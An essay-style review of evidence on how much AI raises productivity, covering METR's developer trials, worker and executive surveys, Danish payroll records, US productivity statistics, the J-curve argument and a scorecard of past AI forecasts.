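An outside analyst, TFD (2026), tested part of this idea in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time across all participants and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. If AI also saved only 12% on the three withheld tasks in the example, the true average would be about 8%. The programmers' expectations are therefore a poor guide to how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks, although they may have withheld the most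 extreme cases.

The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The participant found it plausible that AI had slowed the work at the time, but much harder to believe that the models released a few months later would do so.

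The refusals show that AI had become part of many programmers' routine within a year. That is evidence against slow diffusion among programmers, but it doesn't show how much AI helps them, because the programmers in the first trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down.

#### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys do not require anyone to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, about half of whom regularly used the coding agent Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

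The two questions can have different answers. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of three days. That is many times faster, but without AI the researcher might never have thought the display worth building.

The answers may also be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Nobody knows whether people still overestimate the time they save by 40 percentage points, as programmers did in the first trial. If the respondents did, a reported threefold speedup, which means taking 67% less time, would really be a saving of 27%, or about 1.4 times the speed.

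### Newer tools and newer experiments

The early tools suggested a reply or a few lines of code, whereas agents carry out whole tasks. The broadest evidence on this change comes from an observational study, not a randomised trial. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records from Microsoft and from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, to follow more than 100,000 programmers as they adopted successive tools. They compared each with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier. Programmers who adopted autocomplete saved about 40% more sets of changes to their code than they would have otherwise. The increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer, and 180% when programmers also used agents that work alone.

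People may adopt an agent just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate its effect. The researchers found no sign that adopters were speeding up before they adopted the tools, and they ran the same test on coding tools without AI as a check. They could also compare their method's results for autocomplete with those from Cui and colleagues' randomised trials.

Very few experiments randomly assign people to different models, which is the cleanest way to learn whether better models help more. METR's pilot did, and found its 1.8-fold gain between two models released only a few months apart, though on a single task. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion and argues that assigned tasks cannot show whether programmers accomplish more in their actual work. Both could be right if better models speed up hard tasks but people have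 few of them, or if something else limits how much people complete.

AI can also let people do work for which they have no training. Brosch, Langer and colleagues (*Task Expansion with Generative AI*, 2026) randomly gave AI access to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. AI raised their results on tasks beyond their curriculum by 26 to 31 percentage points, without reducing their understanding of the tasks immediately afterwards. Results like this weaken the bottleneck argument somewhat, because workers whose old tasks disappear could move more easily into occupations short of staff.

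Workers who use AI may still fall short of specialists. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT for data-science tasks outside their skills, in a trial with 573 participants. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it but lower than expert data scientists. Once they had to work without ChatGPT, they were no better at answering technical questions.

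AI can also make people work faster but less well. In *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, Klier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 128 employees of an industrial company to work with or without AI. Those with AI were faster at all three tasks. The quality of their work was higher when they created or presented knowledge, but lower when they acquired it.

Poor work can be harder to notice when people use agents. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work, and finished less as a result. They would have ranked lower in an experiment that counted only completed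 work. The sample is small, and participants chose how much to delegate, but the pattern fits Frey's argument that someone with expertise has to check what AI produces.

### From a faster task to a more productive job

Suppose AI halves the time for tasks that fill 30% of a worker's week. In a 40-hour week, those tasks take 12 hours without AI and 6 hours with it, so AI frees 6 hours, or 15% of the week. If the worker then spends 2 hours checking the results, 4 hours remain, or 10%. In general,

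share of the week freed = share of the week spent on those tasks × (fraction of time saved − fraction spent checking)

The time saved here is 0.30 × (0.50 − 0.17), or about 10% of the week. A worker who uses the 4 hours freed from a 40-hour week as productively as the other 36 gets 11% more done, since 40/36 is 1.11. Even if AI did these tasks instantly and perfectly, it could free no more than 30% of the week. To free more, it would have to help with other tasks, as agents might.

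Researchers can easily overstate how much time AI saves. When METR (2026) estimated time savings from its staff's conversations with a coding agent, it warned that the records left out all the work people did without AI. The saving in those conversations was therefore larger than the saving across the whole job. Specialists also do their own tasks faster than the average professional does, so using the average as the baseline exaggerates how much time AI saves them.

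Time saved on one step of a job is worth little to an employer if the next step cannot go any faster. Demirer and colleagues measured this by following software from the first line of code to a release, which is a version published for others to use. The table compares output after programmers adopted all three kinds of tool with what they would have produced without any.

| Stage of the work | Output with all three tools (without AI = 1) |
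|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes | 2.8 |
| Requests to add changes to a project | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI may write longer code for the same purpose, so the first figure is a poor measure of useful work. People then have to review the changes and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed between tasks. At 0.25, the simple formula for bottlenecks implies that unlimited productivity in half of the work would raise total output by only 26%.

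The researchers found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of apps in their first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, where finding users may be less of a problem.

This is some of the best direct evidence for the bottleneck argument, because it comes from the occupation where AI is most advanced. But a 30% rise in releases is a large gain for any profession, and it could become larger if agents become reliable enough that people review less of their code, or if firms reorganise the later stages.

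Managers can also reduce the benefit of AI by setting targets for how much employees use it. A medical-device company required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, found that 31% of the queries were repeated or unrelated to work. The company then revised its incentives and halved the target, in some branches before others. Queries fell by 30%, almost entirely because people sent fewer useless ones, and monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%.

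Saved time is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Someone who had sent 200 queries would send 60 fewer. At two minutes each, that frees only two hours a month. Other changes to the incentives may have helped. The result is weak evidence about whether AI is useful, but it shows that counting queries is a poor way to measure its usefulness.

### What the experiments support

Optimists can point to measured gains in writing, customer support, programming and technical work, some of them in ordinary jobs. The gains in programming also seem to have grown. METR's first trial found a 19% slowdown, but its second pointed towards a speed-up even though it lost many of the keenest users. Agents have also increased coding activity far more than autocomplete did. The 19% figure is out of date as a description of AI today because it comes from models that are almost two years old.

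Sceptics have better support for the claim that large time savings on tasks lead to much smaller gains in finished work. They also have good reason to distrust what people report about their own speed. Neither finding implies that AI's effect on the economy will be as small as Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66%. A 10% gain in jobs that produce half of all output would raise overall labour productivity by about 5%.

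Most of these experiments tested models that are already out of date. The customer-support tool used a version of GPT-3, Noy and Zhang's writers used an early ChatGPT, and even METR's pilot in November 2026 used a model that Anthropic had since replaced. Researchers need months to recruit people, run a trial and analyse it, and the leading models now change several times a year. Comparing an old model with a new one is faster and avoids asking anyone to give up AI, but it measures only the improvement from one to the other. To learn how much AI helps in total, researchers still need people who will work without it, and programmers willing to do so are becoming hard to find.

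## Company records, jobs and national productivity figures

Many programmers now refuse to work without AI, and most other workers will never take part in an experiment. To measure AI's effect on a whole profession or country, researchers therefore have to use surveys, payroll records, company accounts and national statistics. These sources cover far more people than any trial, but without random assignment it is harder to tell what AI caused. The results also vary widely in size, with scientists reporting that they save most of a working day each week and executives reporting that sales per employee rose by a fraction of a percent.

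### Hours that people say they save

In September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues published *AI in Science*, a Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 45-hour week, that is about 15% of their time. Someone who used those hours as productively as the other 38 would get about 18% more done.

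Some of the extra work seems to pile up. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and AI raises the number its scientists propose from ten to thirteen. The backlog grows by three a month and the number of results stays at ten. The laboratory still gains if its scientists test the best ten of the thirteen, but that gain would not appear in a count of hours or papers.

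The seven hours saved are also the scientists' own estimate. The programmers in METR's first trial overestimated their time saving by about 40 percentage points, and an error that large would turn the scientists' saving into a loss. Some people do notice when AI slows them down. The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* describes five hours spent with Claude on an article that would previously have taken one. Models have improved since METR's first trial, and the scientists may be better judges than the programmers were, but the survey could not test whether their estimates were accurate.

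### Pay and working hours in Denmark

Payroll records don't depend on anyone's memory. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations where chatbots should be most useful, including software development, accounting and teaching. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024, and the researchers linked their answers to official monthly records of their pay and hours up to December 2024. They then compared the change in users' pay since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with the change among similar non-users.

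People whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so a simple comparison of pay levels would be misleading. The researchers estimated that the effects on pay and hours were both close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots daily or who said they saved more than an hour a day.

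The March 2026 version of the paper, an earlier version of which was called *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, has the same main result but gives more detail on changes within jobs. Where employers encouraged or supported chatbots, roughly 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them. About 35% of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or making sure that people followed rules on its use. Some teachers who had never used a chatbot also had extra work, mostly because their students used one. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Pay grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed Danes, but there were too few of them to move the average.

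The study is good evidence about pay but much weaker evidence about productivity. The researchers had no record of what each person produced, and their data on company revenue stopped in 2022. If a chatbot let someone do 4% more work, and a quarter of that gain reached their pay within two years, their pay would rise by 1%, which the researchers could not have distinguished from zero. The records also end before AI agents came into wide use.

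### How many firms use AI, and what executives report

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. About 5% said yes in February 2024. By December 2025 the share was 18%, and 21% expected to use AI within six months. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) quotes these rates but reports a far higher one from its own survey. That survey questioned senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Across the four countries 69% of the firms used AI, and in the United States 78% did.

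Part of the gap probably comes from what each survey counts. The executives could name any of several technologies, including robotics and image-generating software, and only 41% of firms used language models to write text. The Census figure also counts every business equally, whatever its size, and in February 2024 the 5% of businesses that used AI employed about 9% of workers.

Most use is light. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. American employees averaged about 1.8 hours. If AI doubled their output during those hours, they would save 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week.

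Asked about the past three years, 89% of the executives said AI had not affected sales per employee, and more than 90% said it had not affected the number of people they employed. The average gain in sales per employee across all firms was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year. Among the roughly 11% of firms that reported any effect, the average was about 2.6%.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, described a similar split to Yicai, a Chinese business news service, in July 2026. He thought perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to use AI and become much more productive. Most had not really started. Others had become less productive for the time being, because they had hired people to explore AI and had nothing to sell from it yet.

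The survey is too coarse to detect small gains. Executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted any gain below 5% as 2.5% and any larger one as 7.5%. A manager whose firm had gained half a percent could reasonably have answered "no impact". If all the firms that gave this answer had gained half a percent, the average would be about 0.7% instead of 0.29%.

The Market Monetarist cites the survey as proof that the Solow paradox is "alive and well". But the same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and the Americans among them expect 2.3%. That is nearly twice the 1.2% gain in labour productivity that Acemoglu's inputs imply over ten years. These executives have forecast their own sales a year ahead quite accurately, but the effect of a new technology three years ahead is harder to forecast.

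### Profits outside the technology industry

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, judges AI by its effect on profits. In October 2026 he warned that it was giving "zero financial payoff" to many firms and that mainstream American companies were pulling back on AI spending, according to Moore (2026) in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*.

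Slok had made a similar argument in July, using figures reported in *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype* (Rogelberg, 2026). Between early 2023 and early 2026, the profit margins of seven very large technology companies rose from about 15% of sales to 25%, while margins at the other companies in the S&P 500 share index stayed at around 10%. Slok thinks that gains outside technology may come eventually, but more slowly than share prices imply.

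Profit margins can stay flat even if AI makes companies more productive, because competition can force them to pass the whole benefit to customers. A company with $100 of sales and $90 of costs has a margin of 10%. If AI cuts its costs by 3%, to $87.30, and it keeps its prices, its margin rises to 12.7%. But if its competitors save as much, they may all lower their prices until the margin is back at 10%, which happens when the company charges about $97 for what it used to sell for $100. Productivity has risen and customers are better off, but Slok's chart would look the same.

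The gains that executives report would be too small to see in profit margins. If wages make up 30% of a company's sales, a 0.29% rise in output per worker saves it about 0.09% of sales, which lifts a 10% margin to about 10.1%. The high profits at the seven technology companies also don't prove that AI has made their own staff more productive. One of them, Nvidia, profits by selling AI chips, many of them to other companies in the group.

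Slok's employer, Apollo, has financial interests on both sides of the question. It mainly sells investments outside the stock market, such as private loans, so it may gain if clients decide that technology shares are overpriced. It also invests in data centres, so it may also gain if the boom continues. Readers can easily check his figures against company accounts, so these interests matter more for his conclusions than for his data.

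#### What customers pay for AI

The revenue of AI companies is evidence against the view that AI has no value to business. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and Carollo and colleagues find that developers of AI models now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output. Firms may buy AI because they fear falling behind, and managers may renew a subscription without checking what it achieved, but these explanations become less plausible as firms spend more.

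Even so, the sums are small next to a national economy. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, puts companies' spending on generative AI in 2025 at $30 to 40 billion, about 0.1% of America's roughly $30 trillion GDP. If the companies got benefits worth three times what they paid, their net gain would be a little over 0.2% of GDP. AI revenue can therefore grow rapidly while its effect on the economy remains too small to detect in the national accounts.

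At recent growth rates, the gains from AI could not stay hidden in national productivity figures for long. Todd estimates that the revenue of leading AI developers grew 4.7-fold in 2025. If companies' spending on AI grew that fast for two more years, it would reach about 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. If the ratio of benefit to cost stayed the same, the net gain would be about 5% of GDP.

#### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

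Rogelberg's article also repeats a 2025 finding that only 5% of companies saw a meaningful return from their trials of generative AI. The finding, often quoted as "95% of AI pilots fail", comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA, a group at MIT that interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 managers and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects.

According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into specialised AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put such a tool into successful use. Three quarters of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore failed. The popular claim that 95% failed misreads these figures, and it leaves out general tools like ChatGPT, which nearly 40% of organisations had put into use.

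The sample is also small. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, it represents about three organisations, and the true share could be from about 1% to 16%. A pilot is a cheap way to find out what doesn't work, so even a well-measured failure rate would be hard to interpret without the failure rate for pilots of other new software.

### Missing white-collar jobs

If AI lets firms do the same work with fewer people, the effect might show up in employment figures before it shows up in profits. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Axios's article on the report, *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs.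 The report names AI as a possible cause.

We would expect that pattern if AI were responsible. In a follow-up question, Yotzov and colleagues asked British executives who expected AI to reduce their workforce how this would happen. The executives said about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

The timing fits less well. White-collar employment began to fall five months after ChatGPT came out, and ten months later only 5% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Something else probably caused the early part of the decline. Interest rates had risen steeply, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that technology companies were using AI as an excuse to correct their overhiring. An executive at one of them had admitted to him that the company was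 "right-sizing".

The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumed trend. If there were 50 million white-collar jobs at the start of 2020, growth of 1.5% a year would have raised the total to about 55.3 million by now, while growth of 1% would have raised it to about 53.5 million. That difference of 1.8 million is larger than the whole gap. Americans hold roughly 160 million jobs, so even if AI accounted for every missing job and firms produced just as much without them, output per worker would be only about 1% higher.

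Employment data on young workers provide more specific evidence. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that an earlier version of this research found a 16% fall relative to other workers, and no fall among older workers or in less exposed jobs.

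Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes in several exposed occupations. They could also see which workplaces had adopted AI, and those that encouraged chatbots had not reduced their share of young workers any more than the others. Young workers' share of jobs in these occupations fell by about 0.6 of a percentage point, and they calculated that chatbots could explain at most 0.14 of it. Firms might also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, which the comparison would miss. The Danish records stop at the end of 2024 and the American ones continue for another eighteen months, so AI may have begun to affect young workers' jobs during that time.

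Brookings' review *Research on AI and the labor market* finds that the evidence on AI's present effects is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups of workers are premature.

### American productivity since 2023

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

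Even TFP can rise without better technology, for example when a factory adds a night shift and gets more output from the same machines. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco therefore publishes a version that also removes the effects of changes in workers' skills and in how intensively firms use their staff and machines. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) gives these yearly growth rates for American business.

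| Period | Output per hour | Adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Growth in output per hour has risen by one percentage point since 2022, but growth in adjusted total factor productivity has risen by only 0.2 points. More equipment and more intensive use of it contributed 1.3 points a year to growth in output per hour, nearly double their earlier contribution. Some of that equipment is in data centres, so AI may have raised labour productivity by attracting investment without yet making the rest of the economy more efficient.

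Li also compared industries. If AI were behind the faster growth, the industries that use it most should have contributed more to growth than they used to. The contribution from professional services rose more than that of any other industry, but the contributions from information, finance and education, where adoption is also high, did not rise.

In May 2026 the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* estimated the chance that the United States had entered a lasting period of fast productivity growth. Its model put the chance at 57% using labour productivity and 21% using adjusted total factor productivity (TFP). When run on data up to 1997, after the computer boom had begun, the model gave similarly unclear results, and labour productivity again gave the more hopeful answer. This is a good reason not to treat today's weak TFP as proof that no boom is coming.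 But the model may give equally mixed results when no boom follows.

Furman thinks AI has affected demand much more than productivity. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Adding the extra spending from higher share prices brought the effect to about 0.6%. Neither figure includes any productivity gains. Furman (2026) wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that "if you squint, you can see signs of" such gains, but that the signs were debatable and not large.

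In July he had told Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, and rejected the idea of 10% growth. Mihov disputed even the half point. By his calculations, total factor productivity did not drive labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, and then fell in 2026.

If all of Furman's half point came between the start of 2023 and mid-2026, it amounts to about 0.14 of a point a year. The executives' answers imply about 0.1, and Acemoglu's inputs about 0.12. These estimates are rough and come from very different methods, but they suggest that AI's early effect on productivity has been about as small as Acemoglu predicted. However, his figure is an average over ten years, and new technologies usually spread slowly at first. If AI has already reached that average while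 most firms barely use it, the total over the decade will probably be larger than he expected.

### Why half a point is hard to detect

Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, explains that statisticians calculate output per hour from separate figures for spending and incomes, prices, and hours worked, all of which contain errors and change as more data arrive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put growth in output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.6%, then raised it to 4.9%. Growth over the whole year was revised from the 2.1% in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%. That 0.3 percentage point revision is about twice the yearly effect of AI implied by Furman's estimate.

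Figures for single quarters are even less reliable. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity and Costs* shows that the bureau also reported growth of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025, when productivity had risen by only 1.9% over the year. The bureau has evidently lowered that quarterly figure since, because it now calls the 4.9% of 2026 the highest rate since 2020.

Suppose the figures were perfect. Growth would still vary from year to year with recessions, recoveries and much else. If each year's growth typically differs from its trend by one percentage point, and one year's difference doesn't affect the next, the time needed to detect a change in the trend is roughly

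years needed = (2 × typical yearly difference / change in trend)²

A change of half a percentage point in growth takes (2 × 1 / 0.5)², or 16, years to detect. A change of one point takes four years, and a change of 0.1 points takes 400. But a rise in growth from 2% to 10% would be unmistakable within a year. National productivity figures will therefore not settle the disagreement between Acemoglu and Cowen for a long time. They could quickly confirm Amodei's forecast of growth above 10%, but so far they show no such growth.

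Detecting a change would also not show that AI had caused it. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Some commentators saw AI's influence in 2025, when the American economy grew by 2.2% while employment grew by about 0.1%. But output has outpaced employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

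Comparing firms is a better way to measure AI's effect than waiting for national figures to change, because two firms in the same industry face the same recessions and interest rates. The Danish researchers did this for pay and jobs. Researchers could do the same for output once company accounts for the years since 2022 are available.

### The productivity J-curve

Optimists can answer weak productivity figures with the argument of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, that a new general-purpose technology first makes productivity look worse than it is and later makes it look better. While firms reorganise, national accounts count the hours people spend on training, redesign and new systems, but leave out much of what those hours produce because the firm does not sell it.

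In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers each make one unit a year. For two years, five of them stop their normal work to reorganise the firm around AI. The five then return to making the product, and each of the 100 workers makes 3% more than before.

| Year | Workers reorganising | Units made | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 95 | −5% |
| 2 | 5 | 95 | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 103 | +8.4% |
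| 4 | 0 | 103 | 0% |

Output falls and then rises above its starting point, roughly in a J-shaped curve. A statistician who looked only at the first year would wrongly conclude that AI had done harm, but looking only at the third year would overstate its benefit, because most of the 8.4% rise comes from five people going back to their old jobs.

This could be happening now. It fits Furman's example of firms that have hired people to explore AI but have seen no benefit yet. Humlum and Vestergaard also think their results fit the early part of a J-curve, since Danish employers were paying for training and workers were spending time checking output and fitting AI into their routines. But the same results would fit a technology that creates as much work as it saves. The two explanations can be told apart only later, when the reorganisation should have raised productivity.

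A J-curve with no date could fit any result. Messer, who has spent ten years building an AI business called Collective[i], expects AI to show up in the productivity data after five to eight years, instead of the fifteen he counts for computers. Counting from ChatGPT's release, that means between late 2027 and late 2030. If AI is in heavy use by 2031 and measured TFP is still growing by 0.7% a year, this version of the argument will have failed.

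The size of the hidden investment can be checked sooner. Firms' unmeasured spending on reorganisation would hide half a point of growth every year only if it rose each year by half a percent of GDP, which is about $150 billion in the United States. After three years it would be $450 billion a year, more than ten times what Messer says companies spent on generative AI in 2025. Firms may well spend several times as much on reorganising as on the technology, but ten times would take a great deal of staff time, which researchers could measure with surveys. Executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week do not seem to be leading an effort on that scale. A smaller J-curve, hiding perhaps a tenth of a point of growth a year, is easier to believe.

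Researchers can also follow individual firms. If the argument is right, early adopters of AI should fall behind similar firms at first and then overtake them. A 2025 working paper from the Census Bureau found this pattern in the early use of AI in industry, according to Messer. Most of the AI in that study was older than chatbots, so the result supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how long the same pattern would take with generative AI.

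### Benefits that GDP leaves out

Another reply is that much of AI's benefit goes to people who pay nothing for it. Someone who asks a free chatbot to explain a lease may save $300 on a lawyer. That person is better off, but GDP is $300 lower until they spend the money on something else.

Economists can estimate such benefits by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI and published the result in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. The average American user wanted $98 to go without it for a month. Across about 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024, or 0.3% of GDP. If the whole benefit arrived over two years, a measure of growth that included it would have been about 0.15 percentage points higher each year.

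The figure is therefore about as large as the estimates of AI's effect on measured productivity. Adding the two would roughly double AI's contribution but would not make it very large. The answers may also exaggerate the benefit to society. Like the social media users in the experiment that Acemoglu cites, some people may want AI mainly because their colleagues or classmates have it.

Earlier technologies had unmeasured benefits too. Search engines, online maps and free video improved people's lives a great deal while adding little to GDP. Unmeasured benefits can explain why AI seems to matter less than earlier technologies only if AI's are growing faster than theirs did. Economists could test this by repeating the survey every year, ideally paying some participants to actually give up AI.

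## Forecasts, bets and how they turned out

A modest effect of AI may take more than a decade to appear in national statistics, but many people have made forecasts about AI for specific dates, some of which have passed. Optimists who were wrong mostly expected AI to change ordinary work sooner than it did, while sceptics who were wrong mostly expected it to take much longer to pass some test.

### Promises that came late

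In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for research on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both periods have now ended. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

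AI has become useful for reading scans. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast-cancer screening with AI found 29% more cancers than the usual method and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. But radiologists also carry out procedures, discuss cases with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton based advice about a whole occupation on a forecast about one task, and hospitals that followed that advice would now be short of staff.

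Forecasts about self-driving cars were further off. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. It had none in 2020, and only began a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car. In 2018 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, planned to buy up to 20,000 cars by 2022, enough for about a million trips a day. In early 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 57,000 a day. The cars' limited ability to drive themselves caused much of this delay. People readily use Waymo's cars where they can drive without supervision, and its rides more than tripled in 2025.

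In his best-known missed forecast, Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. That September, the share across the software industry was far below 90%. Amodei later said that AI had reached 90% on most teams inside Anthropic, but he had not limited his forecast to one company. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of useful output, because AI has increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases.

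Some optimists have also overestimated economic growth. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in the early 2000s that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares this with actual growth from 2002 to 2024, which averaged about 2%. Kurzweil had written that the economy was "capable" of faster growth, so he could blame the central bank for holding it back. But growth did not speed up over those years even though computers improved enormously, as he had expected.

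### Sceptical forecasts that AI overtook

Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was "hitting a wall". He repeated the claim in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2025), *‘It’s almost tragic’*, he called the model underwhelming and "not the quantum leap that a lot of people were led to expect". He also described himself as a realist who had foreseen the problems.

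Marcus was right that GPT-5 was not AGI, and many users were disappointed. But later results have counted strongly against his view that it showed AI progress hitting a wall. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept climbing, and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In partial defence of Marcus, he had long recommended combining neural networks with software that follows explicit rules, and the Riemann proof used both Claude and the proof checker Lean. But he never said which score or date would show that there was no wall, so nobody can say exactly when he was wrong.

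After ChatGPT earned a D on his autumn 2022 labour economics midterm, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that no AI would get an A− or better on at least five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and compared enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria. He had won all 24 of his previous bets, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

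Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*). Caplan suspected that the answers had got into the model's training data, so he tried an exam from a new course. GPT-4 got the top mark (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). Caplan has since written that Barnett "seems likely to beat me". His 95% may be a fair estimate of how often technologies disappoint their buyers, but it is of little use for predicting how soon a program will pass an exam.

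Experts on AI made similar mistakes about mathematics. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within about 27 years. Three years later, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's part in the proof makes this an imperfect test, but OpenAI's models have since settled other old questions with much less help.

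Even some people who worry about rapid AI progress have underestimated it. In early 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasters often score a probability p by its squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Christiano's error is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is at most 0.71, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. One result can't show that either is a poor forecaster, since events with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve.

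Barnett had lost confidence in an earlier forecast. He and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of several milestones by January 2026. One milestone was scoring above 90% without a calculator on MATH, a set of competition problems. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% on a sample of these problems in 2024. A comment on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* admits that "my AI timelines were simply too long" and that extending past trends would have predicted that the bet would be lost.

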